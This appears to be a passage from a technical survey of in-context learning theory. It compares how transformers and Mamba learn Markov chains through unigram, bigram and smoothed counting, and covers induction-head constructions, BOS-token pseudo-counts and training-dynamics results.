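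With plentiful training data and tasks, the kernel learner needs prompts of length on the order of d^k to recover the degree-k part. The feature learner recovers all parts at once from prompts of length on the order of d, if σ has a linear part. Attention uses that linear part to estimate the hidden direction, and the learned curve then supplies the rest.

Let cₖ² be the share of the output variance due to degree k, and let the prompt have αd examples. For large d, the errors are

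kernel learner: c₁²/(1 + αc₁²) + Σ_{k≥2} cₖ²

feature learner: 1 − Σₖ cₖ² rᵏ, with r = c₁²/(c₁² + 1/α)

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, σ was 75% linear and 25% quadratic. With five examples per dimension, the formulas give an error of 0.41 for the kernel learner and 0.25 for the feature learner. The kernel learner learns none of the quadratic part, while the feature learner recovers more than half of it. Experiments with 16 inputs agreed closely with the theory.

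Linear attention would not have this advantage without the learned curve. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear attention alone extracts only the linear part of such a function. The rest of the function acts as noise, and more training data or longer prompts do not remove the resulting error.

An experimenter could use the different scaling to test a full transformer by training models on single-index functions with, say, 10, 20 and 40 inputs and recording how long the prompt must be before each model has learned half of the quadratic part. The model behaves like a fixed kernel if the required length roughly quadruples each time the number of inputs doubles, and is finding the hidden direction if the length only doubles.

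Garg and colleagues' original family of networks is unsuitable for this test. Its 100 hidden units have 2,000 input weights, far more than 100 examples can determine, so even a feature learner could not find them all. With 20 inputs, kernel regression would also need several hundred examples to learn most of the quadratic part, and at 100 examples it has learned about a third.

Gu and colleagues derived their scaling for one layer of linear attention and list softmax attention and deeper transformers as open problems. A 12-layer transformer could combine the two approaches, for example by using early layers to find directions and later ones to fit a function along them.

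A simpler test would use the transformer that Garg and colleagues already trained, but on functions with 2 hidden units instead of 100. If the variance of the output weights also rises from 2/100 to 1, the covariance K stays exactly the same, so the average error of kernel regression at 100 examples is still 0.15. But a function with two hidden units has only 42 weights, so a method that finds the hidden directions could do much better. If the transformer's error stayed near 0.17, the transformer would be behaving like kernel regression, whereas a large drop would be evidence of feature learning.

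## Markov chains against unigram and bigram counting

Markov chains allow a clearer test than small neural networks because the Bayes-optimal prediction has a short formula and simpler counting rules often give noticeably different predictions on the same prompt.

### The task and its optimal forecast

A transition matrix describes a Markov chain of order 1. Row i lists the probability of each token after token i. Edelman and colleagues drew a new matrix for every sequence, mostly with an alphabet of two or three tokens. (With a finite pool of matrices the optimal forecast is different, a case that *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* analyses.)

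Each row comes independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. For V tokens and a single parameter α, its density is proportional to

p₁^(α−1) · p₂^(α−1) · … · p_V^(α−1)

Most of the experiments use α = 1, which makes every possible row equally likely. A smaller α gives more probability to rows that concentrate on a few tokens.

Suppose the current token has already had N successors in the prompt, and cⱼ of them were token j. The probability of these successors is the product of the pⱼ^cⱼ. Multiplying it by the prior density gives

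p₁^(c₁+α−1) · p₂^(c₂+α−1) · … · p_V^(c_V+α−1)

This is another Dirichlet density, with cⱼ + α in place of α. Successors of other tokens don't matter, because the rows are independent. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by their sum, so the optimal forecast is

P(next token is j) = (cⱼ + α) / (N + αV)

This is additive smoothing, which is called Laplace smoothing when α = 1. D'Angelo and colleagues give the same formula for chains of order k, with the last k tokens in place of the current one.

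The forecast is also a weighted average of the observed frequency cⱼ/N, with weight N/(N + αV), and the uniform forecast 1/V, with the remaining weight. Smoothing therefore matters less as the current token recurs.

### The first token

The derivation assumes that the first token carries no information about the transition matrix. But Edelman and colleagues drew the first token from the chain's stationary distribution, which gives each token's long-run frequency. If the first token is A, that is slight evidence that A is common, and hence that A tends to follow A.

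The effect is largest at the start of the sequence. With a vocabulary of two tokens and α = 1, the exact probability of another A after a single A is 0.59, but the formula gives 0.5. The first token contributes only one factor to the posterior regardless of the sequence's length, so the discrepancy soon becomes negligible.

*From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by drawing the opening tokens uniformly at random, which makes additive smoothing exactly optimal. Experimenters who prefer a stationary start can instead correct the reference by sampling transition matrices from the Dirichlet posterior and weighting each by the long-run frequency it gives to the first token.

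### One sequence by hand

In the sequence A B A C A B B A, over the three tokens A, B and C, the current token is A, which has previously been followed by B, C and B. The table gives four forecasts and their distances from the Laplace forecast. The KL divergence is measured from the Laplace forecast to the other one.

| Forecast | A | B | C | Total variation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
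| Raw bigram counts | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.17 | infinite |
| Laplace-smoothed bigram | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed unigram | 5/11 | 4/11 | 2/11 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

A is the most likely next token in the unigram forecast, because four of the eight tokens are A, but the least likely in both bigram forecasts, because A has never followed A. Prompts like this one are therefore good for telling the two kinds of counting apart.

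On a short prompt with N = 3 and αV = 3, the Laplace forecast lies halfway between the raw-count forecast and the uniform forecast, so it is equally far from both in total variation. It is also closer to the uniform forecast than to the unigram one. Such a prompt does not distinguish smoothing from uniform guessing. Estimators can therefore rank differently on one short prompt than they do on average or on longer prompts.

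Adding one to each unigram count only approximates the best unigram forecast. The best forecast would use the distribution of long-run frequencies that random matrices produce, which Edelman and colleagues note has no simple form in general. For two tokens, the distribution can be calculated, and it puts more weight on frequencies near one half. If the tokens were drawn independently with a frequency from this distribution, the forecast probability of another A after one A would be 0.61, compared with 0.67 from adding one.

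### Three stages of training

Edelman and colleagues' main model had two attention layers, no feed-forward networks and vectors of only 16 numbers per position. The sequences were 100 tokens long. At intervals during training, they measured the KL divergence between the model's forecast after the last token and the uniform, unigram and bigram forecasts.

At first, the model's predictions were closest to the uniform forecast. Their divergences from both the unigram and bigram forecasts then fell quickly, and the unigram forecast became clearly the closest. The loss hardly changed for a long time, staying close to that of unigram counting, and then dropped again. During this second drop, the predictions moved away from the unigram forecast and towards the bigram one, and the loss ended close to the Bayes-optimal value.

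Training went through the same stages with all ten random seeds, but the drops came at different times. Averaging the curves over seeds could therefore make several sudden changes look like one gradual change.

The sizes of the drops also make sense. For two tokens and very long sequences, the expected log loss is about 0.69 nats per token for guessing, 0.56 for unigram counting and 0.48 for bigram counting, so unigram counting achieves about three fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

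When the Markov chains had more than three possible tokens, Edelman and colleagues needed sequences of 200 tokens to see the unigram stage clearly. At 100 tokens the loss still had a plateau, but the unigram and bigram predictions were too similar to tell which one the model matched. A comparison that uses prompts that are too short could therefore miss a stage.

Single-layer transformers did not improve noticeably on unigram counting even with eight times as much training, with or without feed-forward networks and with either of two ways of encoding position. The sequences 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1, from Bondaschi and colleagues, illustrate what unigram counting misses. Both contain three of each token and end in 1, so any rule that uses only the token counts and the current token must give the same forecast for both. Laplace smoothing of the bigram counts gives the next token a probability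 of 1/4 of being 1 after the first sequence and 3/4 after the second.

The pattern extends to chains of order 2, for which the optimal forecast uses trigram counts. During training on sequences of 200 tokens, the predictions of a model with two layers of three heads each were closest first to the uniform forecast, then to the unigram, bigram and trigram forecasts, and its loss ended near the optimum. Models with a single head per layer did no better than bigram counting. A close match to bigram counting can therefore be either a temporary stage or a model's end point, and an experimenter can tell which only from the training history or a larger model.

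### Removing the unigram signal

Learning unigram counting first might help a model learn bigram counting later, or might delay that learning. Edelman and colleagues tested this by changing the training chains. They used two tokens and linked the two rows of each transition matrix.

At one extreme, the second row was nearly a copy of the first, so the current token hardly matters and unigram counting is close to optimal. At the other, the second row was nearly the first in reverse, so both tokens have almost equal long-run frequencies and unigram counting is hardly better than guessing. The researchers trained models on these two kinds of chain and on mixtures of them, then tested all the models on the original task.

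Models trained without a useful unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau, even though the test chains did have that signal. Edelman and colleagues take this as evidence that the unigram solution delays learning of the bigram solution.

The small gain from learning bigrams after unigrams may explain part of the delay. In the original task, a model that already counts unigrams can gain only about 0.08 nats per token by switching to bigrams. The gain is about 0.19 nats when the rows are exactly mirrored and the first row is uniformly distributed. A model that has not yet learned anything can gain a similar amount in both tasks, 0.21 nats in the original and 0.19 in the mirrored version. The unigram solution may therefore slow learning mainly by leaving less to gain, without making bigram counting harder to find.

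### Why training pauses

A long plateau suggests that the loss is nearly flat around the simpler solution. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, prove a version of this for Markov chains of any order and any alphabet. They choose weights that make a simplified two-layer transformer predict from raw k-gram counts, with k smaller than the task requires. At these weights, the gradient of the loss approaches zero as the sequence length and the scale of the attention weights go to infinity. They call such a solution a near-stationary point.

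The reason is a cancellation. If q is the model's forecast and p the true distribution, the slope of the loss in the direction of a weight θ is

E[ Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) · ∂ log qⱼ / ∂θ ]

The first factor is the forecast error, and the second is the effect of a small change in θ. Varre and colleagues show that, at the k-gram solution, this effect depends only on the chain and the last k − 1 tokens, so the errors can cancel.

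In an example chain of order 2, A follows the pair AB with probability 0.9 and the pair BB with probability 0.1, and the two pairs are equally common. After B, bigram counting forecasts A with probability 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after AB and 0.4 too high after BB. A weight change that raises the forecast after every B helps after AB exactly as much as it hurts after BB, so the average slope is zero.

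To do better than bigram counting, the model has to treat AB and BB differently. In Varre and colleagues' construction, this requires a first-layer head to supply the token two places back and a second layer to use it. Both parts are off at the bigram solution, and turning on either one slightly has no effect by itself.

At finite sequence length the gradient is not exactly zero, and part of it is proportional to the expected squared error of the k-gram frequencies. Varre and colleagues state that this part shrinks exponentially with sequence length, but the expected squared error of an observed frequency normally shrinks only in inverse proportion to length. The gradient would still vanish in the limit, but it might be substantial on sequences of 100 tokens.

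The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach these points or how long it will stay there, but the experiments give some evidence. Varre and colleagues trained their simplified transformer on chains of order 2, with five tokens and sequences of length 32. Both first-layer heads initially spread their attention evenly over earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, which supports bigram counting. Then one head moved to the token two places back, and the loss fell again. In further runs, the gradient was small on the plateaus and rose sharply between them.

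However, the stages depend on the architecture. When Varre and colleagues added feed-forward layers, the bigram plateau disappeared and only the unigram one remained. A single head came to attend to the last two tokens at once. Training may therefore slow down at a near-stationary point, but some models go around it.

Edelman and colleagues offer a complementary explanation for why unigrams come first. They analysed a minimal model with one set of weights for how far to look back and another for matching tokens. The first step of gradient descent starts to improve the matching weights, but it favours looking at the current position instead of the previous one. If the matching weights are still almost uniform, the result is unigram counting. Looking back by one token becomes dominant only in the second step. However, in experiments this minimal model spent little or no time at the unigram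 solution, so the analysis does not fully explain the transformer's long plateau.

Sharing weights between the input and output layers can also lead a transformer to forecast long-run frequencies. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, trained single-layer transformers on sequences from one fixed chain, so the model could store the transition probabilities in its weights. In one experiment, 1 followed 0 with probability 0.5, and 0 followed 1 with probability 0.8. After a 0, the model with shared weights gave 1 a probability of 0.38, the long-run frequency of 1. Without shared weights, the model learned the correct probability of 0.5.

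The shared-weight model had reached a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss. Training can leave a near-stationary point on a plateau but may stay at a local minimum indefinitely. The model's match to unigram frequencies does not involve learning from the prompt, because the frequencies are the same in every sequence. A test with a new chain for each prompt avoids this ambiguity.

### How sharp the final match is

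Bondaschi and colleagues looked more closely at trained models' final forecasts. They compared transformers with Mamba on Markov chains of order 1 to 4 over two tokens. Mamba is a type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. They gave each model the same test sequence and compared its forecasts at each position with those of additive smoothing.

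A one-layer Mamba followed the optimal forecast closely along the whole sequence. A two-layer transformer followed it "less sharply" and with more variation, and a one-layer transformer failed to follow it. The L1 distances from the optimal forecast showed the same pattern across Markov orders, and Mamba had a smaller excess loss than the transformers at every order. It is therefore fair to say that the two-layer transformer "matches Laplace smoothing", but some of its remaining distance from the optimal forecast is due to the network rather than the difficulty of the task, since another small network gets closer.

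Much of Mamba's advantage comes from a convolution, a small filter that combines each token with the few before it. Without the convolution, a one-layer Mamba had an average excess loss of 0.11 to 0.16, even when the researchers increased its width from 10 to 1,000, compared with about 0.08 nats for unigram counting on long sequences. A two-layer Mamba without convolution learned the task, and so did a one-layer transformer with convolution added. A model must link each token to its predecessor before it can count pairs, so the number of layers matters mainly because an extra layer can provide that link.

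Mamba's advantage may not extend to chains with much longer memories. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that if a network keeps a running summary of fixed size, that size must be exponential in the order of the chain, because the summary has to hold the counts for every context. The best transformer construction they cite needs three layers and a width that grows only linearly with the order.

### The smoothing constant and the length of the prompt

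A forecast close to Laplace smoothing will often be close to other bigram estimators too. The table gives distances calculated for two tokens with uniformly random rows: the average total variation distance from the Laplace forecast to raw counting and to smoothing with a constant of ½, and the root-mean-square distance from the Laplace forecast to the true probabilities.

| Earlier occurrences of the context | Raw counts | Constant of ½ | True probabilities |
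|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The distances between bigram counting rules shrink roughly as 1/N, but their distance to the true probabilities shrinks only as 1/√N, so on long prompts the rules are much closer to one another than to the true probabilities. A close match between the model and a bigram rule on such prompts shows that the model counts pairs, but gives little evidence of how it smooths the counts.

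In a binary sequence of 128 tokens, each context occurs about 64 times on average for a chain of order 1, which has two contexts, but only about 8 times for a chain of order 4, which has 16. A model that counted perfectly but did not smooth would be about seven times as far from the Laplace forecast at order 4 as at order 1. So if the L1 distance rises with order, the cause could be poor smoothing, a failure to find the right contexts, or both.

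A sharper test of smoothing would infer the constant from the forecasts. With two tokens, suppose the current context has occurred n times and 1 followed it n₁ times. If the model forecasts 1 with probability q, its implied constant is

β = (n·q − n₁) / (1 − 2q)

Suppose a context has occurred four times and has been followed by 1 each time. A forecast of 0.83 implies a constant of 1, 0.90 implies 0.5, and 0.95 implies about 0.2. After 100 such occurrences, constants of 1 and 0.5 give forecasts of 0.990 and 0.995, which are much harder to tell apart. The formula is also unreliable when q is close to one half, so the experimenter should use contexts with lopsided counts.

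The expected smoothing constant follows from the training distribution, as the ridge penalty does in noisy linear regression. A model trained with α = 0.5 should have an implied constant of 0.5, and one trained with α = 1 should have 1. If both models had the same constant, they would be smoothing without adapting the amount to the prior. The implied constant should also stay the same across prompt lengths and counts. If it drifts, the model is following a different rule that only resembles additive smoothing.

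Bondaschi and colleagues trained a simplified Mamba whose final step divides each token's score by the total, which makes any constant added to the counts directly visible inside the network. During training with α = 1, the part of the scores that did not depend on the counts converged to 1. An ordinary transformer turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which has no single number that plays this role, so evidence about its constant has to come from its predictions.

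Another experiment by Bondaschi and colleagues shows that long prompts can be misleading. They trained Mamba only on chains with transition probabilities between 0 and 0.5, then tested it on chains with probabilities between 0.5 and 1. The table gives the absolute difference between Mamba's forecast and the Laplace forecast at several positions in a test sequence.

| Position | Difference from Laplace smoothing |
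|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 |
| 50 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.001 |

The forecasts at position 300 alone would suggest that the model had learned Laplace smoothing, but its early forecasts were far off. The late match is also surprising because the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training chains would never forecast a probability above 0.5 for a transition whose probability was always below 0.5 in training. Mamba's later forecasts nearly equal the Laplace forecasts, which do exceed 0.5 on such chains, so on these prompts Mamba was closer to a general counting rule than to the optimal predictor for its training distribution.

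## How attention counts and smooths

Trained two-layer transformers forecast Markov chains much as smoothed bigram counting does. The usual explanation of how attention could count is a circuit called an induction head, in which two attention layers find earlier places where the current context occurred and use the tokens that followed. The textbook version of this circuit produces raw counts, but the trained models' forecasts are closer to smoothed ones. D'Angelo and colleagues described two ways the circuit can smooth the counts and looked for both inside trained models.

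### Copying, matching and averaging

For a Markov chain of order 1, every position in the first layer attends to the position just before it, whatever the tokens are, and copies the token there. Each position then holds its own token and the previous one.

In the second layer, the last position's query is the current token, and each position's key is a copy of the token before it. The score is β if the two tokens match and 0 if they differ. After the softmax, a position with a match gets e^β times the weight of one without. Each position's value is its own token, represented as a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other. The weighted average of these lists gives the predicted probability of each possible next token.

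If β is very large, attention splits nearly all its weight equally among the matching positions. The average is then each token's share of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which is raw bigram counting. For a chain of order k, the first layer can use k heads, each copying the token from a different distance, and the second layer compares all k tokens at once. A very large β then gives raw counts of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the same k-token context.

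The sequence A B A C A B B A shows what happens when β is smaller. Seven positions have a predecessor. Three of them match because they follow an A, and they hold B, C and B. The other four hold A, A, B and A. Each matching position has weight w = e^β, and each of the others has weight 1. The predicted probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 3/(3w + 4), (2w + 1)/(3w + 4) and w/(3w + 4). The last two columns of the table give the total variation distance between these predictions and those of the two kinds of bigram counting.

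| Forecast | A | B | C | From raw counts | From Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| w = 10 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| w → ∞ (raw counts) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Laplace | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

With w = 1, attention ignores the context, and each token's forecast probability is its frequency among all tokens after the first. With w = 10, the forecast gives A some probability even though A has never followed A, so moderate attention smooths the counts.

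Attention doesn't smooth the counts the way Laplace's rule does. Dividing all the weights by w leaves the raw counts of 0, 2 and 1, plus extra counts of 3/w for A, 1/w for B and nothing for C, whereas Laplace's rule adds 1 to each. No value of w reproduces the Laplace forecast here, and the closest, w ≈ 4.7, gives a forecast that is 0.07 away.

### Partial matches

When the context has several tokens, a position can match it in part. In D'Angelo and colleagues' estimator, position s has the weight

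exp( β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + βₖmₖ )

where mᵣ is 1 if the token r places before position s equals the r-th most recent token of the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The forecast for a token is the total weight of the positions that hold it, divided by the total weight of all positions.

If we treat the same sequence as a chain of order 2, the current context is B A. This pair occurred once before, followed by C. The pair C A shares only the recent token and was followed by B. The pair B B shares only the older token and was followed by A. Three other pairs match in neither place and were followed by A, A and B. If both β's are equal, the weights are w + 2 for A, w + 1 for B and w² for C. With w = 10, the predicted probability of C is 0.81. Raw counting would give C a probability of 1 from a single observation, and Laplace smoothing would give it 0.50.

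Designers of n-gram language models met the same problem decades ago, since long contexts are informative but rarely repeat. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the raw forecasts of every order,

λ₀ · (unigram) + λ₁ · (bigram) + … + λₖ · (order k)

with fixed weights λ that sum to one, usually tuned on held-out text. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that when all the β's are equal, their estimator is also a mixture over orders. It differs from Jelinek–Mercer smoothing in two respects.

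One difference is that the mixing weights depend on the prompt, whereas Jelinek–Mercer smoothing would use the same weight wherever the bigram forecast exists. In the order-1 example with w = 10, the forecast is 0.79 times the bigram forecast plus 0.21 times the unigram forecast. The bigram weight would have been 0.56 if only one of the seven positions had matched, and zero if none had.

The other difference is that Jelinek–Mercer smoothing shortens the context only from its older end, while the transformer's estimator also uses contexts that match the older token but not the recent one, such as B B in the example.

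Katz back-off uses the longest context that has data. The transformer's estimator does something similar when attention is very sharp. If no position matches the context fully, the weight goes to those with the largest overlap. Katz's method also lowers the observed counts slightly and gives the saved probability to continuations that have not yet followed the context. With very sharp attention, the transformer's estimator gives such continuations no probability if the context has occurred at all.

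A fixed β causes trouble on long prompts. If the order-1 example were ten times as long, with the same proportions, the bigram forecast would still have a weight of 0.79. The optimal rule would by then be close to raw counting, because 30 observations need little smoothing. So attention has to become sharper as the prompt grows. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate β for which the partial matches add α to each count on average. For order 1 it is

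e^β = 1 + (T − 2)/(αV)

where T is the sequence length and V the number of tokens. For order 2 with five tokens and α = 1, their more general formula gives e^β ≈ 8 at 64 tokens and e^β ≈ 85 at 1,024.

### Pseudo-counts from a beginning token

Many language models put a special beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS token, in front of every prompt. Attention to this token can supply a constant pseudo-count, as additive smoothing requires. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, the BOS token's value is the list (1/V, …, 1/V), which favours no token, and its attention score is a constant κ that does not depend on the prompt. The forecast for token j becomes

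(e^κ/V + weight of positions holding j) / (e^κ + weight of all positions)

Now let the BOS token weigh αV times as much as one full match, and let β grow. Partial matches drop out, and what remains is

(cⱼ + α)/(N + αV)

where cⱼ and N are again the counts after the current context. This is additive smoothing with constant α.

In the order-1 example with α = 1, the BOS token has weight 3w, which adds w to each of the three tokens. At w = 10 the forecast is (0.20, 0.48, 0.31), which is 0.04 from the Laplace forecast in total variation, and it converges to the Laplace forecast as w grows. With the BOS token, attention can therefore match sharply and still smooth, and the same κ − kβ works at every prompt length.

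This means the smoothing constant α can be measured from attention as well as inferred from the forecasts. If attention is sharp, the attention on the BOS token divided by the attention on one full match should equal αV, which is 5 for a vocabulary of five tokens and α = 1. This measurement is valid only if the BOS token's value is uniform and the later parts of the network pass the average on unchanged.

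### Two priors, with and without the beginning token

D'Angelo and colleagues tested these ideas on chains of order 2 with a vocabulary of five tokens, which gives 25 possible contexts. In a sequence of 64 tokens, each context occurs only two or three times on average, so smoothing matters a great deal.

They drew the transition tables in two ways. Under the independent prior, they drew each of the 25 rows uniformly and separately, so data about one context carry no information about any other. Under the hierarchical prior, they first drew a base distribution over the five tokens, then a next-token distribution for each token, scattered around the base, and then one for each pair, scattered around that of the pair's most recent token. The scatter is moderate. If a token's probability is 0.4 after B, it varies across the pairs ending in B with a standard deviation of 0.2.

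The two priors call for different smoothing. If the forecaster somehow knew the distribution q after the most recent token alone, the optimal forecast under the hierarchical prior would be

(cⱼ + 5qⱼ)/(N + 5)

The extra counts should therefore be proportional to the shorter context's frequencies, not equal. In practice, though, the forecaster must also estimate q, and the exact answer has no simple formula. Weight on partial matches adds roughly the right kind of extra counts, unlike a constant added to every count.

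The researchers compared three kinds of model. The first was the construction, with all weights except the β's set by hand. The second was a simplified two-layer transformer, called disentangled, that has no feed-forward networks and stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the previous ones. The third was a standard two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per position. They trained each for a million steps, using only the loss on the final forecast.

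| Prior | BOS token | What trained models approach | Where the second layer attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Additive smoothing, the Bayes-optimal forecast | Full and partial matches |
| Independent | Yes | Additive smoothing, the Bayes-optimal forecast | Full matches and the BOS token |
| Hierarchical | Yes | The construction with two trained β's | Full and partial matches |

Without the BOS token, the hand-set construction with β = 100 behaved like raw counting and had a high error on short sequences. When β was adjusted to the sequence length, the construction came close to the Bayes-optimal error, and the trained transformers did about as well. With the BOS token, even the construction with very sharp attention was close to optimal, as were the trained models.

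Under the hierarchical prior, the trained models and the construction had nearly equal errors, clearly lower than those of additive smoothing with any constant tried. The construction had only two trainable numbers here, β₁ for the recent token and β₂ for the older one, while all weights were trainable in the other two models. Since thousands of extra parameters hardly lowered the error, a two-layer network can probably gain little beyond this rule. The learned β₁ was larger than β₂, as expected, since pairs with the same recent token share a parent distribution and pairs with the same older token generally do not. D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that these weights are optimal, and the best values remain an open question under both priors.

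All these comparisons used the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities to the forecast, which measures each predictor's error rather than the difference between two predictors. Additive smoothing is Bayes-optimal under the independent prior, so a small gap in error there still means a small difference in predictions. Under the hierarchical prior, the construction is not known to be Bayes-optimal, so only the divergence between the models' forecasts would establish a match.

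### What the attention patterns add

On the independent task, models with and without the BOS token both come close to the same optimal forecast. Models without the token spread their attention over partial matches, while models with it concentrate on full matches and the BOS token. This difference is obvious in the attention weights but would be hard to detect from the outputs alone. It is the clearest case in the Markov experiments of two networks matching the same reference estimator by different means.

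A model that relies on partial matches adds extra counts that depend on what else is in the prompt, so it should do worse than additive smoothing when other contexts strongly favour a token that rarely follows the current one. Those contexts should not affect a model that uses the BOS token.

In the trained models, the two first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two places back. All three kinds of model, including the standard transformer, showed this pattern on the hierarchical task, so it does not depend on the simplified architecture. In the disentangled models, the second layer's weight matrix also had the predicted form, with blocks that compare each recent token with the corresponding copied one. This is stronger evidence than an attention plot because the weights determine the output almost directly in a network that simple.

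Some of the agreement was built in, though. On the independent task, the model without a BOS token started training with first-layer heads that already copied the right tokens, although training could have changed them. In the models with a BOS token, the researchers fixed that token's input vector at equal shares, so training only had to set how strongly the models attended to it. An ordinary language model has to learn the vector too.

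Symmetry explains another part. The tasks treat all tokens alike, so swapping A and B everywhere leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that under idealised training from a symmetric start, the simplified network keeps this symmetry. So once the first layer copies single tokens, the second can only test whether two tokens are equal. The equality tests in the weights are therefore less surprising than they look, and the informative finding is the size of the β's.

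The formula gives a more precise prediction that an experimenter could check in any of these models. Overlaps add up inside an exponential, so the attention on a full match times the attention on a non-match should equal the attention on a recent-only match times the attention on an older-only match. A network that breaks this rule could still produce a similar-looking plot by putting more weight on larger overlaps.

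Even an exact attention pattern shows only how much weight each position gets in the average, not what the network takes from that position or what later layers do with it. The constructions output the average directly as probabilities, but a standard transformer ends in a softmax, so to forecast a frequency it must first convert it into something like its logarithm. Attention plots don't show that step. An intervention would be more convincing than a plot. If a model smooths through partial matches, forcing its second layer to attend only to full matches should turn its forecasts into raw counts.

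### How large the network must be

A first layer with k heads is a natural way to copy k tokens, but *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives two alternative constructions with a single head per layer.

The simpler construction uses only attention and relies on depth. After one layer, each position holds its own token and the one before. The next layer adds the two tokens held two positions back, making four, and the number keeps doubling until the last layer can compare whole contexts. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of k. The stated count is log₂(k + 1), rounded up, but this seems to leave out the final matching layer. For k = 1 it gives one layer, while the construction described for that case has two.

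The other construction has three layers for any order. One head attends to the last k tokens at once, with weights that double at each step back, and stores the weighted sum. The context B A, with A most recent, becomes one part A and two parts B, while A B becomes two parts A and one part B. Every context gets a different sum, just as every whole number has a different binary form. The second layer computes the same sum for the context that precedes each position, and the third compares the two. The network has to scale the sums to the same length for the comparison to work. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that recentres and rescales the numbers at each position, can do this.

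*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva et al., 2025) reduces this to two layers with one head each. Both sums cover almost the same tokens, so the feed-forward network between the attention layers computes one from the other by removing the oldest token and adding the current one. The number of parameters does not depend on the chain's order k, but each parameter needs roughly k + log T bits of precision.

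Trained models can also work with few heads. Edelman and colleagues' single-head models stopped at bigram counting on chains of order 2. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer for longer. Their two-layer models came close to the optimal loss on chains up to order 4, and their three-layer models did so up to order 8, the highest order they tried. So a plateau at bigram counting is not necessarily the limit of a single-head model. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, single-head model on chains of order 3. Its first layer attended to the last three tokens with weights that increased with distance, much as in the constructions.

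These circuits all match raw counting when attention is sharp enough, but they would smooth differently. With doubling weights, similarity depends mostly on the oldest token. If the current context is B A and a full match scores 1, the context B C scores 0.8 because it shares only the older token, and C A scores 0.2 because it shares only the recent one. At moderate sharpness, this circuit would smooth mainly with counts from contexts that share the older token, the opposite of what D'Angelo and colleagues' models did under the hierarchical prior. Weights that halve with distance would favor contexts that share the recent token instead. Prompts whose current context has never occurred before would be a good test, because the circuits then have only partial matches to use.

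Rajaraman and colleagues prove lower bounds for attention-only models in which attention depends only on position in all but the last layer. To match whole contexts, such a model needs a depth that grows with log k if it has one head per layer, and at least k − 2 heads in its first layer if it has two layers. These bounds do not apply to their trained models, which had layer normalisation and feed-forward networks.

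For a single layer they have a bound without that condition. To compute order-3 counts over three tokens to within 1/(3T), a model with H heads, d numbers per position and p bits of precision must satisfy

2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

This rules out small models on very long prompts. But with 1,000 tokens, 16 bits and one head, 19 numbers per position are enough to meet this requirement. So the failure of single-layer transformers on the much shorter sequences in Edelman and colleagues' experiments must have another explanation, such as limits on what training can find.

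### Whether training finds the circuit

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent finds such weights for chains of order 1 in a reduced two-layer model. In the paper's trained transformers, only three blocks of weights grew, one in each attention layer and one in the output layer. The reduced model keeps these three blocks but fixes the one in the output layer. Training adjusts the first attention layer before the second.

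At the start, the second layer matches tokens only weakly. The gradient then strengthens the first layer's attention to each earlier position according to how much the token there reveals about the current one. In a Markov chain, a token two places back affects the current token only through the token in between, and so it reveals less. Attention to the previous position therefore grows fastest, until it takes up nearly all the weight. In the second stage β grows until it is of the order of log T. The final loss exceeds the best possible by at most the order of

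log T / T^(cγ)

where c is an unspecified constant and every transition probability is at least γ divided by the number of tokens.

The growth of β with log T fits D'Angelo and colleagues' account well. At any finite length β is finite, so partial matches (for order 1, the other positions) keep some weight. This training approaches raw counting only on long sequences.

The proof does not extend easily to longer contexts, because the heads all start out alike and training must assign them different earlier positions. Nichani and colleagues give a construction with k heads and found the predicted copying pattern in trained models. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty by starting each head with a bias toward a different position, and proves convergence for longer contexts in three stages. A feed-forward network first selects which earlier tokens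 to use, the heads then concentrate on those tokens, and finally the matching scale grows. Each stage is much slower than the one before, which suggests that the stages might also appear in this order when all the weights train together. The paper's experiments found this order.

The selected tokens may be only part of the context. The selection stage scores each set of positions by how informative it is, with a penalty for size. When all contexts are equally common, adding a token to the set raises its score only if it multiplies the information by more than the size of the alphabet. With an alphabet of five tokens, a second context token that only tripled the information would not be selected. The trained model would then use bigram counts on a chain of order 2, which an experimenter might mistake for incomplete training even though the selection stage had finished.

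The guarantee is also weak for prompts of ordinary length. Chen and colleagues bound the difference between the trained model and hard matching by a constant times L^(−1/8), where L is the prompt length, so the prompt must become 256 times longer to halve the bound. The proof covers training only until the matching scale reaches (log L)/8. At that scale, a full match in a 100-token prompt would get only 1.8 times the weight of a non-match. In practice, training may well continue past that point.

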